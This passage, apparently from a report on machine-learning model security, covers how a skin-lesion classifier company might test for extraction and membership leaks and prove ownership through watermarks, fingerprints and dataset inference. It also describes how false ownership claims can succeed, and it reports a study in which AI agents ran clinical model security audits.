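| Someone tests for membership | Exact probabilities, 50 canaries and 640 retrained heads | TPR of at most 1% at an FPR of 0.1% |
| Someone reconstructs melanomas | The true weights and 100 varied reconstructions | At most 60 closer to a training photograph than to any in an equally large set of new ones |

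The first three pass marks compare the attack with what someone could achieve without the company's answers. In the first test, the attacker should try both solving for the head and training a full substitute, and the better result counts.

The membership test uses exact probabilities because a thief who recovers the head would have them. Using 500 canaries would distort a training set of only 1,600 photographs, so the plan uses 50 and trains more heads, 640 in total. This gives 32,000 trials, half of them without the canary in the training set, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. At ten minutes per head, training takes about four and a half days.

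At the 1% pass mark, if a tenth of the photographs an insurer tested were in the training set, only about half of those flagged as training data would actually be training data. An unprotected head would probably fail this test. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2.3$ would guarantee a pass, but it might cause too many wrong diagnoses. For reconstruction, the probability of getting more than 60 matches by chance alone is below 2%.

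These marks are judgements, and a company with more sensitive data might set stricter ones. It should write them down before the test, so that no one is tempted to relax them after a disappointing result.

### Using AI agents as auditors

Many companies that deploy medical models lack the staff to run such tests. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave the work to AI agents. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and instructions with pseudocode. It had to write and run code for four checks: adversarial changes, membership inference, distance to the decision boundary, and whether the model's probabilities matched real frequencies.

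Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 correctly. The 18 runs cost $12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $8 with GPT-4.1 and $27 with GPT-4o, so price is hardly an obstacle to an audit.

However, the clinical models worked on tables of measurements, not images, and the agents only had to reproduce known results from detailed instructions, not discover a weakness or adapt an attack to a defence. They combined the results into a security score that Eniolade had designed and nobody had independently validated. Two of the clinical models got perfect marks for resisting adversarial changes, but Eniolade acknowledges that the attack may have been too weak to find changes that worked.

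An agent could probably run much of the lesion company's plan, but someone should first check that each attack succeeds against an unprotected version of the model. If an attack fails there too, its failure against the protected model is not evidence that the protection works.

### Watermarks that survive copying

An owner can watermark a model by training it to give unexpected answers on a secret set of images, which helps the owner recognise a stolen copy. For example, the lesion company could add a small coloured square to photographs of ordinary moles and train its classifier to label them as melanomas. A suspect model that also labels these photographs as melanomas probably comes from the original.

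This watermark can identify a model whose weights were stolen, but an attacker who trains a substitute usually queries the original with only ordinary images, so the substitute never learns the response to the square. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) measured this loss on a digit classifier in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*. With an ordinary watermark, the original model gave the planted label for 99.98% of the secret images, and the copy did so for 0.31%.

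Their solution makes the model process watermarked images in the same way as real images of the class it is told to assign. When training on the watermark, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. $\text{SNNL}_l$, the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer $l$, is high when the features of watermarked and real images are mixed together. The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly training encourages this mixing. A copy that learns to recognise the class then tends to learn the watermark too.

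| Task | Ordinary watermark in the copy | Entangled watermark in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The watermark reduced accuracy by 0.81 points on average. It was also hard to remove. When Jia and colleagues deleted rarely used units from copies on two tasks, lowering the watermark's success rate below 20% also lowered accuracy by more than 40 points.

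The lesion company would have to stop freezing its backbone to use this method, because the mixing happens in the network's inner layers. It would also be building a deliberate fault into a medical product. Anyone who discovered the coloured square, such as a clinic planning insurance fraud, could use it to make the model diagnose a harmless mole as melanoma.

### How many matching answers are enough

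Jia and colleagues use a t-test to compare how often the suspect and unwatermarked models give the secret answer. They needed fewer than 100 queries for 95% confidence, even on CIFAR-10. The calculation is simpler if the owner already knows the rate $p$ at which innocent models give that answer. The chance that an innocent model gives it at least $k$ times in $n$ queries is then

$$\Pr(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

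Suppose the lesion company sends 50 watermarked photographs to a rival's service, which labels 15 of them "melanoma". If models that weren't copied assign these photographs to the 8 classes at random, $p$ is 12.5%, and the chance of 15 or more matches is roughly 1 in 1,200, which looks like strong evidence of copying.

But suppose the coloured square makes the public backbone represent moles as slightly irregular, and innocent classifiers built on it answer "melanoma" 25% of the time. The chance is then about 0.25, so about a quarter of innocent models would do the same. The company therefore has to measure $p$ on innocent models that share its backbone rather than assume they answer at random.

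### Fingerprints and dataset inference

A fingerprint requires no change to the model, because it uses mistakes the model already makes. In one method, described in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the owner trains some copies of the model and some independent models. The owner then alters images until the original and its copies give a particular wrong answer but the independent models don't. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes on these images is probably a copy.

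Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model has learned from the owner's private training images. For each image, the owner measures how much it must change before the suspect model assigns it to another class. Training tends to push decision boundaries away from the training images. If the distances differ significantly between the private images and images not used to train the owner's model, the suspect model has probably learned from the private images, either directly or through the owner's model. *Dataset Inference* (2021) argues that combining many images makes the method work even when the model has not overfitted, whereas membership inference on a single image may be little better than guessing.

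*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that the method can also wrongly identify a model as stolen if it was trained on similar data. To keep these errors rare, the owner has to reveal many private images, and each one takes hundreds of queries. The lesion company would therefore have to send its patients' photographs to the firm it suspects of theft.

### When innocent models look alike

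Two companies that build lesion classifiers on the same ViT-B start with identical features, and their models may make many of the same mistakes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Holmes* that ownership tests on fine-tuned vision models can fail in two ways. Dataset inference can mistake an independent model for a stolen one when the two have similar training data, because both learn the same general features. Tests that use a harmless watermark, which changes the style of some training images but keeps their correct labels, can miss stolen copies because the fine-tuned models don't learn the watermark well enough.

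*Holmes* tries to separate what a model learned from its owner's data from what any similar model would learn:

1. Fine-tune a model on the owner's data, but add a trigger and wrong labels to the images that the owner's model learned best. This model keeps the general features and loses much of what is specific to the private data.
2. Fine-tune the same public backbone without those images, to stand in for an innocent model.
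3. Train a small classifier to distinguish the owner's model from the innocent one by how their answers differ from those of the first model.
4. Apply the classifier to the suspect and use a statistical test to decide.

Zhu and colleagues report that this detected several kinds of theft on standard datasets. But they fine-tuned whole networks, and the lesion classifier's small head may contain too little specific information for the method to work as well.

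Newer methods don't necessarily address the problem. *LiteGuard* (2026) tests its fingerprints on independent image classifiers of nine designs, all trained from scratch, so its results can't show how often it would mistake an honest company's model for a stolen copy because it used the same public backbone as the protected model.

### False claims of ownership

A dishonest rival could also accuse the lesion company of theft. To prevent accusers from inventing evidence later, an ownership test could require them to register the secret images, with a timestamp, before the suspect model exists. Most published schemes don't mention a timestamp, but Liu and colleagues assumed one for every scheme they attacked and showed that false accusations could still succeed. In their attack, the accuser trains a model for the same task, uses it to make adversarial images, and registers them. Such images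 often fool other models too, so later models give the registered answers even though they weren't stolen.

False claims succeeded against all six ownership schemes tested, including entangled watermarks, fingerprints and dataset inference, when the threshold was halfway between typical scores for independent and copied models. With the strictest threshold, they still succeeded against five. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service gave the answer the accuser had registered on about 68% of the accuser's images, enough for a false claim to own the service to succeed. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the accuser's models. The claims could work even when the accuser's model was much less accurate than the suspect's (75% against 86.3% in one test).

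*FIT-Print* (2025) tested three fingerprinting methods and similarly found that, after the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. It proposes targeted fingerprints as a remedy.

Liu and colleagues suggest having a judge generate the secret images, or train several independent models and reject any claim that would also identify all of them as stolen. A company can make it harder for others to claim that its model is a stolen copy by training the model to resist adversarial images. In their test, this cut the matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered the model's accuracy by about three points.

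### Preparing evidence for the lesion company

The lesion company should register a timestamped cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and training records now, and keep its query logs. If it later suspects a rival of copying its model, it should run the same ownership test on the rival's model and on classifiers trained independently on the same backbone with other clinics' photographs. If the rival's model scores higher than all 19 classifiers in a set of 19, the chance of that happening without copying is about 1 in 20, assuming the rival's model was built in a comparable way. Using 99 classifiers would reduce that chance to 1 in 100.

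If the rival's service returns full probabilities and its model also uses the unchanged public backbone, a court-appointed expert could solve for the model's head with 769 queries. If the rival had stolen the lesion company's head by solving for it before the company introduced confidence bands, the two heads would have nearly the same parameters, apart from a shift common to all classes. Two companies training on different photographs would be very unlikely to arrive at such similar parameters independently. This test wouldn't catch a rival that had trained a new head on the lesion company's answers.

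Even good evidence of copying may not be enough in court. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* warns that the law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner may lose that protection once a model leaks. The company's contracts should therefore also forbid clinics from training models on its model's answers. The company could then take legal action over a clinic's logged queries and the resulting copy without proving that the model was still secret.
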